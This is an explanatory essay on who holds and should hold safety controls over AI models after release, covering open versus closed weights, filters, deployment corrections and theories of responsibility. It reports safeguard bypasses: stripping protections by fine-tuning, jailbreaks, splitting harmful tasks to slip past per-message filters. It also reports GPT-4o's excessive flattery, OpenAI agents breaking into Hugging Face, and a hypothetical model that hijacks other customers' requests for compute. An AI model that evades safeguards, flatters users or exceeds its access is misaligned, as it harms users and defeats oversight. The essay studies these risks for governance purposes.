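# Who should be responsible for safety controls on AI systems once they are widely released

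## What control remains after an AI model is released

After an AI model is released, somebody has to monitor how people use it, repair its safeguards when they fail and, if it proves dangerous, restrict or withdraw it. This work could fall to the company that trained the model, the firms that modify or distribute it, the organisations that use it, or governments. How much any of them can do depends heavily on whether the company releases the model for download or keeps it on its own servers.

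### Models and weights

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them. They start out close to random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output is close to what its makers want. To run the finished model, a computer loads the weights, converts the user's request into numbers and calculates a reply. The company that trained the model does not need to be involved. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples to change the weights and therefore the model's behaviour.

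The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, so people can use the model only through a service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and alter. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. A company controls your dealings with a closed-model helper, but you can take an open-weight one home and do what you want with it. The comparison leaves out companies that download an open-weight model and offer it to others for a fee, and much of the difficulty in assigning responsibility starts with them.

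People often call open-weight models "open source", but this is usually wrong. Most developers who publish weights hold back the training data and training code, and some attach licence conditions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

### Safeguards, and where they run

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use or behaviour. The feature of a safeguard that most affects who keeps control is its location, which is either in the model's weights or in a separate program on the server that runs the model.

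Developers have several ways of putting safeguards into a model's weights, and every copy of the weights carries the results. They can leave hazardous material, such as virology papers, out of the training data so that the model learns less about the subject. They can train the model to refuse by having people rate sample answers, then training it further towards the kind of answer that rated well. They can also collect jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and train the model to resist them, but so far attackers have kept finding new ones. Researchers have also tried to make trained models forget dangerous subjects, but these methods are unreliable.

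A filter is a separate program, sometimes a smaller model, that checks each request before the main model receives it and each answer before the user sees it. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. This matters because a user can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several conversations, and a filter that checks one message at a time may pass every piece. Other monitors check the model's written reasoning or its internal calculations. A sandbox limits what an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself, such as running code) can access. All of these controls run on the machines of whoever operates the model, and that operator pays for the extra computing.

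An operator can leave out safeguards that are separate from the model's weights, such as filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think these tools are well worth publishing alongside open weights, but that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contains the same judgement. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out that optional filters still prevent accidents, deter unskilled abusers and give honest firms something to build on. Safeguards built into the weights are harder to remove, though further training can remove them too.

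A developer can also publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, but it can't act on a breach until it finds out about it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited, as evidence that such terms give little practical security.

### Forms of release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* arranges the options for releasing a model on a scale from closed to open. At the closed end are models that nobody outside the company can use, such as Google's Flamingo. Next come models available only through one application, such as the image generator Midjourney v7, and then models with an API, which lets customers' own software send requests to the model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4. OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-5, while keeping the weights on its own servers. All of these count as closed.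 On the open side are models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, followed by models whose developers also publish the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

Developers lose the most control over a model when they let customers download it rather than only fine-tune it on the developer's servers. Customers have used fine-tuning services to strip the protections from closed models, but Toh and Jain (2026) observe in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer can detect such an attempt and revoke the result. Once a customer has downloaded the model, the developer can do neither.

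A developer can publish a closed model later, but it can't close a model once its weights are published. Thinking Machines, which favours publishing and released its Inkling models with open weights, acknowledges in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that release is irreversible and argues for doing it in stages. Z.AI took this approach with its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, and wider access and an API followed. The company planned to publish the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

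The Chinese developer DeepSeek bases how it releases a model on how capable the model is, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a Chinese news report of December 2026. If a model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model already available, DeepSeek may publish it. If it matches or beats that model but falls short of the world's best, DeepSeek must first test it with its guardrails off and consider a staged release. If it reaches the world frontier, the weights stay private unless DeepSeek can show an adequate margin of safety. This reasoning resembles the test of marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. A known weakness of that test is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

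Model weights can also be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025. A developer would have about as little control over a stolen closed model as over one with published weights, but nobody would have prepared for its release.

### The parties

Many different parties can handle a single model. Meta trained Llama and released it, which makes Meta the developer. Another group fine-tuned Llama on medical material to produce Meditron, and so became a modifier. Anyone can download published weights from a model library, such as Hugging Face. People without the hardware to run a model can buy access from a hosting company, which runs open-weight models on its own servers. A hospital that gave Meditron to its doctors would be a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, and the doctors would be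 users.

These are roles, and one company can fill several. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) lists GitHub as a site that shares model files, Civitai as one that runs models, and Hugging Face as one that does both. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines takes on the hosting company's powers and tasks. The neobank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Any monitoring and filtering that Anthropic and OpenAI did for those engineers is now up to whoever runs the new models.

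The state usually acts by ordering or forbidding the other parties to do things. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. According to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, the United States has tried several times to restrict access to leading models case by case. The US framework for such models at first exempted open-weight ones, but by August the White House was reportedly planning to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

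### Who holds each means of control

Toh and Jain list what a developer can do while it hosts its own model: monitor use, set limits on it, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads a copy, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy, and most of them pass to whoever runs it.

| Means of control | Closed model | Open-weight model run by a hosting company | Open-weight model on a private machine |
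|---|---|---|---|
| Watching use | Developer; the deployer within its own product | Hosting company; the deployer within its own product | Only the machine's owner |
| Limiting or banning users | Developer; the deployer for its own customers | Hosting company, though a banned user can go to another host or download the weights | Only the owner |
| Changing filters | Developer, for everyone at once; the deployer can add its own | Hosting company; the deployer can add its own | The owner, who can also remove them |
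| Updating the model | Developer, for everyone at once | Developer or a modifier can publish a new version; the hosting company decides whether to run it | Developer or a modifier can publish a new version; the owner decides whether to install it |
| Shutting the model down | Developer | Hosting company, on its own servers only | Only the owner; a library can stop further downloads from its site |

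The columns describe copies of a model, and copies of a single open-weight model can be in several places at once. Its developer may sell access to it while hosting companies offer competing services and thousands of people run it at home, so none of them sees all of its use.

Hosting companies keep some control over the models they run for customers. They can see directly what customers do with a model, so Partnership on AI wants them to monitor use and enforce their terms. It is unclear how much of all open-weight use passes through such companies. The largest models need costly hardware and expertise, which probably pushes many people towards a hosting company. Tse and colleagues think these requirements also limit misuse of private copies of those models mostly to well-resourced actors. But a well-resourced actor can remove the safeguards and publish the result, and then other people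 don't need the skill to remove them.

### A dangerous capability, two months after release

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March. On 1 May an outside researcher finds that a sequence of prompts gets it to write working attacks on the control software of water-treatment plants. The developer's tests had missed this. The researcher emails the developer that morning.

If the model is closed, the developer's staff can search two months of stored requests for the same sequence, provided the company kept them. They can shut the accounts that used it and report them, as Anthropic did in 2026 with accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. They can also add a new filter for every user at once, though it will probably block some honest engineers too. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents that year, CBS News reported,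 the guardrails on closed models blocked its work as a suspected attack, and it used open-weight models instead. If an update caused the fault, the developer can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did in 2025 after outside evaluators found that an update to its GPT-4o model made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. The developer can also suspend the model, which cuts off service the same day for every deployer whose product depends on it. Suspending the model does not delete attack code that it wrote in March and a user saved.

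Suppose instead that the developer published the weights and people use the model through hosting companies. The developer has no user accounts to search, but it can issue a warning, start work on a corrected version and ask the model libraries to take down the old one. Each hosting company can do nearly everything the developer of a closed model could do, but only for its own customers. If nine out of ten hosting companies act, an attacker can still use the tenth. Some companies will be serving a modified version, which the developer's corrected weights don't fix. Whoever modified it would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights, and they may no longer be available or interested.

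A copy on a private machine keeps working unchanged after the developer releases a corrected version. An honest owner, such as a small water utility that uses the model to check its own code, may install the correction when it hears about it, but an attacker has no reason to. Libraries can delete the files, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual abusers, but this doesn't remove copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's own open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. OpenAI cannot take those copies back. In product safety terms, withdrawal (stopping further supply) is partly possible here, but recall (getting back or disabling the copies already out) is not.

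A government's control shrinks in the same way. With a closed model, one order to the developer affects every user of its service. When other companies host copies, the government needs an order for each company, and some will be abroad. When a copy runs on a private machine, the government first has to find the machine. By then, its time may be better spent repairing the control software at the water plants, because that protects them against copies nobody can find.

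Publishing the weights also has advantages on that day. Researchers can examine the model's internals without asking permission, and the plants' engineers can run it against their own systems to find weaknesses. No single company can cut off a hospital that relies on the model, whether by mistake or under pressure. The closed developer's quick fix may also only delay the problem. The Center for AI Safety newsletter reports a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that the leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, a similar ability could appear in a downloadable model before the end of the year.

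On 1 May a hosting company can switch off its copy of the model within the hour. Many people would say the developer should lead the response, since it made the model and knows the most about it. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation told Cybernews that the business deploying a system has the duty to secure it. Tse and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both treat the question of who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harm as unsettled. For each means of control, the party able to use it, the party that ought to use it and the party answerable for the damage if it fails or goes unused may be three different parties.

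## What it means to be responsible, and whether responsibility follows control

People who argue about who is responsible for an AI model often mean different things by "responsible". Some mean a duty to act beforehand to prevent harm. Some mean the authority to make decisions, such as changing the model or switching it off. Others mean liability, which is having to pay for harm afterwards, or the moral blame someone deserves for acting badly.

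The duty to check a system, the authority to repair it, the blame for a failure and the obligation to pay for the harm can all fall on different parties. Suppose a software company fine-tunes an open-weight model to summarise doctors' notes and sells the result to a hospital. The hospital's rules require staff to check each summary against the notes, so the hospital has a duty. Its contract allows only the software company to alter the model, so the company has the authority to repair it. An engineer at the company notices that the summaries sometimes leave out drug allergies, but hides this from his managers to meet a deadline. Staff on a busy ward skip the check, and a patient receives a drug she is allergic to. Most people would blame the engineer first, but the company's insurer pays her, even though it is not at fault.

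Much of the disagreement about AI comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others. For instance, Mazin Gilbert's view is that the business deploying a system has the duty to secure it, but this doesn't settle who should pay when the system fails.

### The principle and its premises

The most common answer is that responsibility should follow control. Dries Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, defends it for open-weight models. Buytaert founded Drupal, open-source software for running websites, and he is firmly in favour of publishing weights. His argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

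1. People decide what data a model can reach, which tools it can use and whether it can act without approval.
2. Those decisions determine whether harm is possible.
3. Whoever controlled a decision could have made it differently and changed the outcome.
4. People should answer for the decisions they controlled.
5. So each party is responsible for its own decisions, and several parties may share responsibility for one incident.

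A coding agent can write a command to delete a database, but the command does nothing unless somebody has given the agent permission to run it and the database accepts it. Whoever set those permissions could have required a person to approve the command first. Buytaert would therefore make developers responsible for testing and release, distributors for showing where files came from and that nobody has tampered with them, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse.

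He wants regulation to follow the same pattern, and compares it with drink-driving rules. Carmakers certify that their cars meet safety standards, and drivers must pass a test. Bars need a licence they can lose, and in many US states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for harm the customer later causes. Each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision.

The premise that people decide what a model can reach is doubtful for agents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they entered systems that Hugging Face had not opened to them. Buytaert could reply that OpenAI still chose which tools the agents had and how well to isolate them. That seems right, but it makes "control" less precise than setting permissions.

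The principle also combines two claims. One is that nobody should answer for what they could not control. The other is that anyone who could control something should answer for it. A person can accept either claim without the other, and the objections below don't all apply to the same one.

### Giving up control

In the water-plant example, the developer published its model's weights on 1 March and by 1 May could not stop anybody from using them. If responsibility depended on control at the time of the harm, a developer could escape responsibility by publishing the weights.

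That can't be right, and we don't reason this way elsewhere. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it crashes, but he had control when he decided to drive tired. Buytaert counts the release decision among the things an AI developer controls, and says that for a very dangerous model it could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. So responsibility can still follow control if we ask who had control when each decision was made, rather than when the harm occurred.

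How careful the developer has to be is harder to settle. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means mass deaths or something comparably systemic. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one to. His test is for governments and doesn't cover what a developer owes when it publishes a less dangerous model and turns out to have missed something.

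His own comparison with Drupal gives part of an answer. When somebody privately reports a security flaw, Drupal's security team prepares a fix, publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. A model developer could do the same, but some users may not want to install the fix. Drupal's fixes protect site owners from attackers, while a fix that stops a model from writing attack code protects other people from the model's user. The developer can therefore do less after release than Drupal can, so it has to meet more of its duty before release.

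### Many hands

Each company in the chain can truthfully say that it controlled only a small part of what happened. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described a similar problem in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The problem may be worse in a chain of AI companies, because no one is in charge of all of them.

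*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) discusses the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which began when a drilling rig operated by BP exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. The US government assigned BP the duty to manage the clean-up and the liability to compensate the victims long before blame was settled. When Thompson wrote, investigations and court cases had still not entirely determined which of the companies and people involved were responsible for the spill.

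Thompson thinks some of the difficulty comes from describing the harm too broadly. It may be impossible to name a person who caused the spill, but easier to name those who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. He also limits the excuse of ignorance. Executives can be responsible without having foreseen which subordinate would skip which procedure, because competent managers know that people skip procedures. The same approach would help with AI. Perhaps no one person caused the attack on the water plant, but it would be easier to name who removed the filter and who failed to answer the researcher's email of 1 May.

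Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, go further and argue that people are too quick to conclude that responsibility is missing in principle. They attribute the apparent shortfall mainly to how people look for it. Thompson agrees that we can usually find more responsible individuals than we expect, but he doesn't think this is enough. Even after we have blamed everybody for exactly what they did, the harm may far exceed the sum of their faults. The people who knew about a defect may also have had no power to fix it, while those with the power didn't know. This fits open-weight models well, since a hosting company may see suspicious requests but be unable to retrain the model, while the developer can retrain it but never sees the requests.

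He proposes naming overseers in advance, with a specific duty to watch the whole structure and either change it or recommend changes. If the structure fails later, everyone knows who should have acted. He admits that this addresses the problem of many hands by involving even more people. For an open-weight model, the overseer would need power over companies that may never have dealt with one another, so in practice a government would probably have to appoint it. Control would then follow responsibility, because someone would first decide who should be responsible and then give them the control they need.

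### Systems that nobody can predict

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) raises a different problem, that perhaps no one has control. Matthias starts with ordinary products. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. An operating manual divides responsibility for a machine in the same way. The manufacturer uses it to tell the operator what the machine will do, and so transfers control to the operator.

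A machine that keeps learning after its sale breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns from the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer says the lift had changed its own settings since delivery, and the building's managers never told it to ignore the 34th floor. Matthias holds that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. Neither party could have predicted the lift's behaviour, so he concludes that neither can fairly be held responsible. He calls this the responsibility gap, and thinks society will have to live with it because giving up such machines isn't realistic.

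Unlike the lift, a language model normally keeps the same weights after release unless somebody trains it further, so the developer can't say that the model changed itself. But Matthias also points out that nobody can look inside a neural network and see what it has or hasn't learned, so its makers have to try inputs and watch the outputs. Developers still largely look for dangerous behaviour this way, which is why the water-plant developer could test its model and still miss the sequence of prompts.

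Still, someone who can't predict a particular failure may be able to predict that kind of failure. The lift's manufacturer couldn't have known about the executive, but it could have known that somebody would eventually wait too long, and it could have set a maximum wait. Matthias half concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. AI developers know that attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, so they can plan for one to succeed even if they can't predict which.

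Later philosophers have separated a gap in blame, which is roughly what Matthias described, from gaps in accountability and in the active duty to prevent harm. Others reply that a person who sets a machine to work on his behalf takes on responsibility before it acts, so he can't use its unpredictability as an excuse afterwards. Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, and the gap looks much narrower if we separate them. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the lift, but somebody can still have a duty to cap the wait and somebody can still pay. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

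### Control without the means to use it

A small water utility that runs a downloaded model on its own machine has nearly every means of controlling that copy. But it may have only one IT technician, who has never tested an AI model. If responsibility follows control, the utility should answer for almost everything, which seems unfair and unlikely to make anyone safer.

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, find a similar mismatch in the European Union's AI Act. On one reading of the law, a company that fine-tunes a very powerful model even slightly takes on a developer's duties for its changes, including testing and reporting that it may not know how to do. They prefer a reading on which a company takes on these duties only when its changes significantly alter the model's risks, for example by removing its safety layers. Everyone who fine-tunes would still have to check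 that their changes hadn't made the risks worse. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer accept that the cost of checking might deter some smaller companies.

Skill and information are spread unevenly along the chain from developers to deployers. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government report based on public comments, gives good reasons for holding either end accountable. Developers know things about the model that nobody else does, while deployers know where and how people will use it, and some risks appear only in use. The NTIA therefore wants developers to tell deployers what the model is for, and deployers to report back on how it behaves.

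This partly repairs the principle. If the utility lacks information, the developer can have a duty to supply it. A lack of money and staff is harder to fix. We can know who controls a safeguard without knowing how much it would cost them to use it well, or whether somebody else could do the same job for much less.

### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

Under the economic analysis of law, the duty to prevent a harm should go to whoever can do so at the lowest cost, whom lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider. This view is associated above all with the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) applies this kind of reasoning to pollution. The Federalist Society explains the cheapest cost avoider with the example of a factory that pollutes the area around a household. If moving house is cheaper than any other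 remedy, the household is the cheapest cost avoider, even though it was bothering nobody. Many people find that outrageous because the principle ignores fault.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer supplies a closed AI model to 1,000 deployers. The model has a flaw that would cause $20,000 of harm at each deployer, or $20 million in all. The developer can prevent 90% of the total harm by correcting the model for $2 million. Alternatively, each deployer can prevent 90% of the harm at its own site by buying a filter for $10,000.

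If the developer acts, the total cost is $4 million, made up of the $2 million correction and $2 million of remaining harm. If the deployers act, the total is $12 million, because their filters cost $10 million and the same $2 million of harm remains. The developer is the cheapest avoider because it would do once what the deployers would do 1,000 times.

Now suppose the developer has published the weights and each deployer runs its own copy. Only 400 deployers install the correction, at $1,000 each. The other 600 run modified versions that the correction doesn't fit.

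| Who acts | Total cost, closed model | Total cost, published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $20 million | $20 million |
| Developer corrects the model | $4 million | $15.2 million |
| Every deployer buys a filter | $12 million | $12 million |
| Developer corrects the model, and deployers that can't use the correction buy filters | Not needed | $10.4 million |

Publishing the weights makes the developer's correction much less useful, so filters at every deployer now cost less overall than the correction alone. The cheapest arrangement splits the duty between the developer and the deployers. If at least 589 deployers had installed the correction, it alone would again have cost less than filters at every deployer.

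The answer also depends on the type of harm. Suppose the model might misread each deployer's paperwork. The deployers know their paperwork and could check the output for $3,000 each, or $3 million in all. The developer might have to spend $15,000 studying each deployer, or $15 million in all. The deployers would then be the cheapest avoiders, even with a closed model.

None of these figures covers an attacker with a private copy. If repairing the water plants' control software is the cheapest defence against such an attacker, the plants are in the household's position. But even if the plants have a duty to make the repairs, the developer could pay for them. The developer could also have kept the weights private, but honest users would then have lost the benefits of having them, and nobody has a reliable figure for those benefits.

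The main practical weakness of Calabresi's principle is Rizzo's objection, described in *The Economics of Strict Liability*, that courts can't reliably identify who could prevent the harm at lower cost while technology is changing, because the information doesn't exist. Rizzo prefers strict liability, under which whoever caused the harm pays, however reasonably they behaved. AI is close to the worst case for Calabresi's approach, since the price of a filter or the number of deployers that install corrections could change within months. Comparing costs is still useful when the difference is large, as with one correction against 1,000 filters, but it would be unwise to base a law on a small one.

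### When a duty on one company lets another do less

The calculation above also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour when somebody else receives a duty. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), later published in a scientific journal, examines what happens if they do. It describes AI development as a game between two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model and gives it some level of safety. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use and can make it safer. The companies share the revenue, which increases with the safety of the finished product, and each pays for its own contribution. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

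In the simplest version, the developer contributes an amount *d*, the specialist adds an amount *a*, and the final safety is *d* + *a*. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are:

- Developer: (*d* + *a*)/2 − *d*²
- Specialist: (*d* + *a*)/2 − *a*²

Without regulation, each company contributes until a little more safety would cost as much as it brings in. That happens at a contribution of 0.25, so the final safety is 0.50.

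Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product was already safer than that, and the rule makes it less safe. The developer moves first and knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 regardless. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist will supply the whole 0.49, because it still makes a tiny profit and would make none by giving up. The developer therefore contributes nothing, which saves its entire safety budget and loses it almost no revenue.

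These are the results with an equal split, using the formulas of Laufer and colleagues:

| Minimum required | Developer contributes | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer: 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer: 0.50, specialist: 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

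With an equal revenue split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A minimum of 0.49 lowers it only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49, but one just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. A minimum above 0.50 can't backfire, since the product has to end up safer than before. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this simple type has some weak minimum that will backfire, provided each company gets part of the revenue. If the companies can also bargain over the split, the 0.49 rule still lowers safety to 0.49, and the developer's share of the revenue rises from half to about 88%.

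Setting a minimum for both companies doubles the product's safety and increases both companies' profits. They don't do this voluntarily because neither can trust the other. If the developer contributed 0.50 without a binding rule, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. A rule that binds both companies removes that risk. The researchers also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and found both effects there too.

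In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the weak rule to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who can then take less care because someone else will check. He also says that the game doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. It is a way to reason about incentives, and 0.49 is not a prediction. But it does show a weakness in asking which single party is best placed to prevent a harm, because that party may no longer be best placed once it has the duty.

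The game fits the hospital's note-summarising software better than it fits the attack on the water plant. A hospital will pay more for safer summaries, and the software company can make up for some of what the developer left undone. Few customers will pay a developer extra to stop strangers from using its model to attack a water plant, and no company further down the chain can add a safeguard to an attacker's private copy. A minimum standard for that danger therefore has to apply to the developer before it publishes the weights.

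## Developers that keep the model on their own servers

The developer of a closed model can still change it or switch it off after release. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) used the title phrase for changes that a developer makes after release to reduce a danger, and described how a company could prepare to make them. They left out open-weight models because they thought most of the measures would be unenforceable for such models.

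### The range of corrections

O'Brien and colleagues sort corrections into five kinds. The last column applies each to the water-plant example.

| Kind of correction | What the developer can do | In the water-plant example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular people, or serve only an approved list | Close the accounts that used the prompts |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests, users or connected applications | Cap requests per hour, so an attacker can try fewer variations |
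| Restrict capabilities | Filter answers, turn off fine-tuning, retrain the model | Filter out code aimed at industrial control systems |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser | Stop the model from connecting to other machines |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, power down its machines or delete it | Suspend the model until a fix is ready |

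A developer can combine these measures, for instance by suspending the model for everyone except approved hospitals and emergency services. Retraining is not a complete fix, because the usual methods steer a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them.

Shutting the model down is the correction most likely to break customers' products, and in some industries that could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues want narrower options, partly so that a company can respond to a problem without a shutdown. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. They worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more businesses build on them.

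### From preparation to recovery

The framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. O'Brien and colleagues adapted them from the way companies respond to cyberattacks. One of their invented cases covers all four stages. A user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the model hacks into other customers' requests and replaces them with pieces of its own task. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of requests get irrelevant answers.

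Before anything goes wrong, the developer lists the dangers it can foresee, sets a threshold for acting on each and decides who may act. In the hypothetical case, the service automatically cuts off most customers if they mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The developer can also let more people stop the model, as Toyota did when it let any worker on a production line pull a cord to halt the line. Customers who rely on uninterrupted service need a backup, and contracts should say that the developer may restrict the model.

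Monitoring includes checking requests and answers, repeating tests on the released model and following reports from users and the press. Staff then have to separate real incidents from false alarms. If they set the thresholds too low, they get so many alarms that they start ignoring them, but raising the thresholds too far makes them miss real attacks. In the invented case, the 3% limit is triggered, and only a short list of essential customers keeps access.

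Execution means containing the damage and then fixing the cause. Closing an attacker's account takes minutes, but retraining a model and checking that the repair hasn't caused new faults can take much longer. In the invented case, the security staff have concluded by 5 a.m. that somebody is hacking the service. With the chief executive asleep, the team leader consults the plan, shuts the model down without waiting for permission and alerts the government and the company's computing suppliers.

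During recovery, the staff discover that the model did the hacking. They keep it offline and don't replace it with an older version until they know whether that version could do the same. They also tell other developers, whose models may have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues set an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, and would ideally have outsiders test it first. The company should also find out why its original checks missed the problem.

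### What companies have adopted

Much of this is now normal practice, at least at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a short approved list of trusted partners for defensive security work. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model answers instead, which is a small version of the backup that O'Brien and colleagues recommended. Anthropic also promised that a team would watch for reports of serious bypasses at all hours. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for attacking its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and compared the results with what outside researchers had found in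 return for rewards.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the 2023 proposal, which mostly collected methods that security teams already used. Written safety policies have spread since Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, published by the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that had followed by early 2026.

Companies have also promised to report more. Anthropic says it will notify the US government when it finds a significant bypass or pattern of misuse, and share the new safeguards for testing. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and can take complaints about the officer in charge of it to a board member. California's law SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on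 catastrophic risk, as Williams and Freund point out.

The biggest omission is a threshold for withdrawing a model. Anthropic's policy names the people who decide whether to keep offering a model, but it doesn't specify what finding would make them stop. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted the whole industry to agree on how to respond to incidents, but in June 2026 companies still had no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass was.

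### The GPT-4o reversal

OpenAI made its best-known correction voluntarily. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people excessively, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff spent the next two days watching early use and reading user feedback, and that by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid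 creating new faults. About five days passed between the start of the update and the end of the reversal.

The update had included a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

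OpenAI then added tests for flattery and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even if its metrics looked good. It planned to let some users volunteer to test certain updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations, because it hadn't properly announced this one. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found OpenAI's first explanation relatively thin but thought it notable that the company had published one.

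OpenAI was right to make this correction, but it was easy to make because millions of people could see the fault in their own conversations, many of them complained, and OpenAI had an earlier version that worked. Someone who has found a way to get attack code from a model, by contrast, has good reason to keep quiet.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, days after the model's release. Anthropic had to build a new filter, working with the US government while a government order kept the model offline. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the fix inconveniences honest customers. Some of this overblocking is deliberate. Anthropic's filters block many requests that are probably harmless so that a small bypass exposes only those and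 nothing more dangerous.

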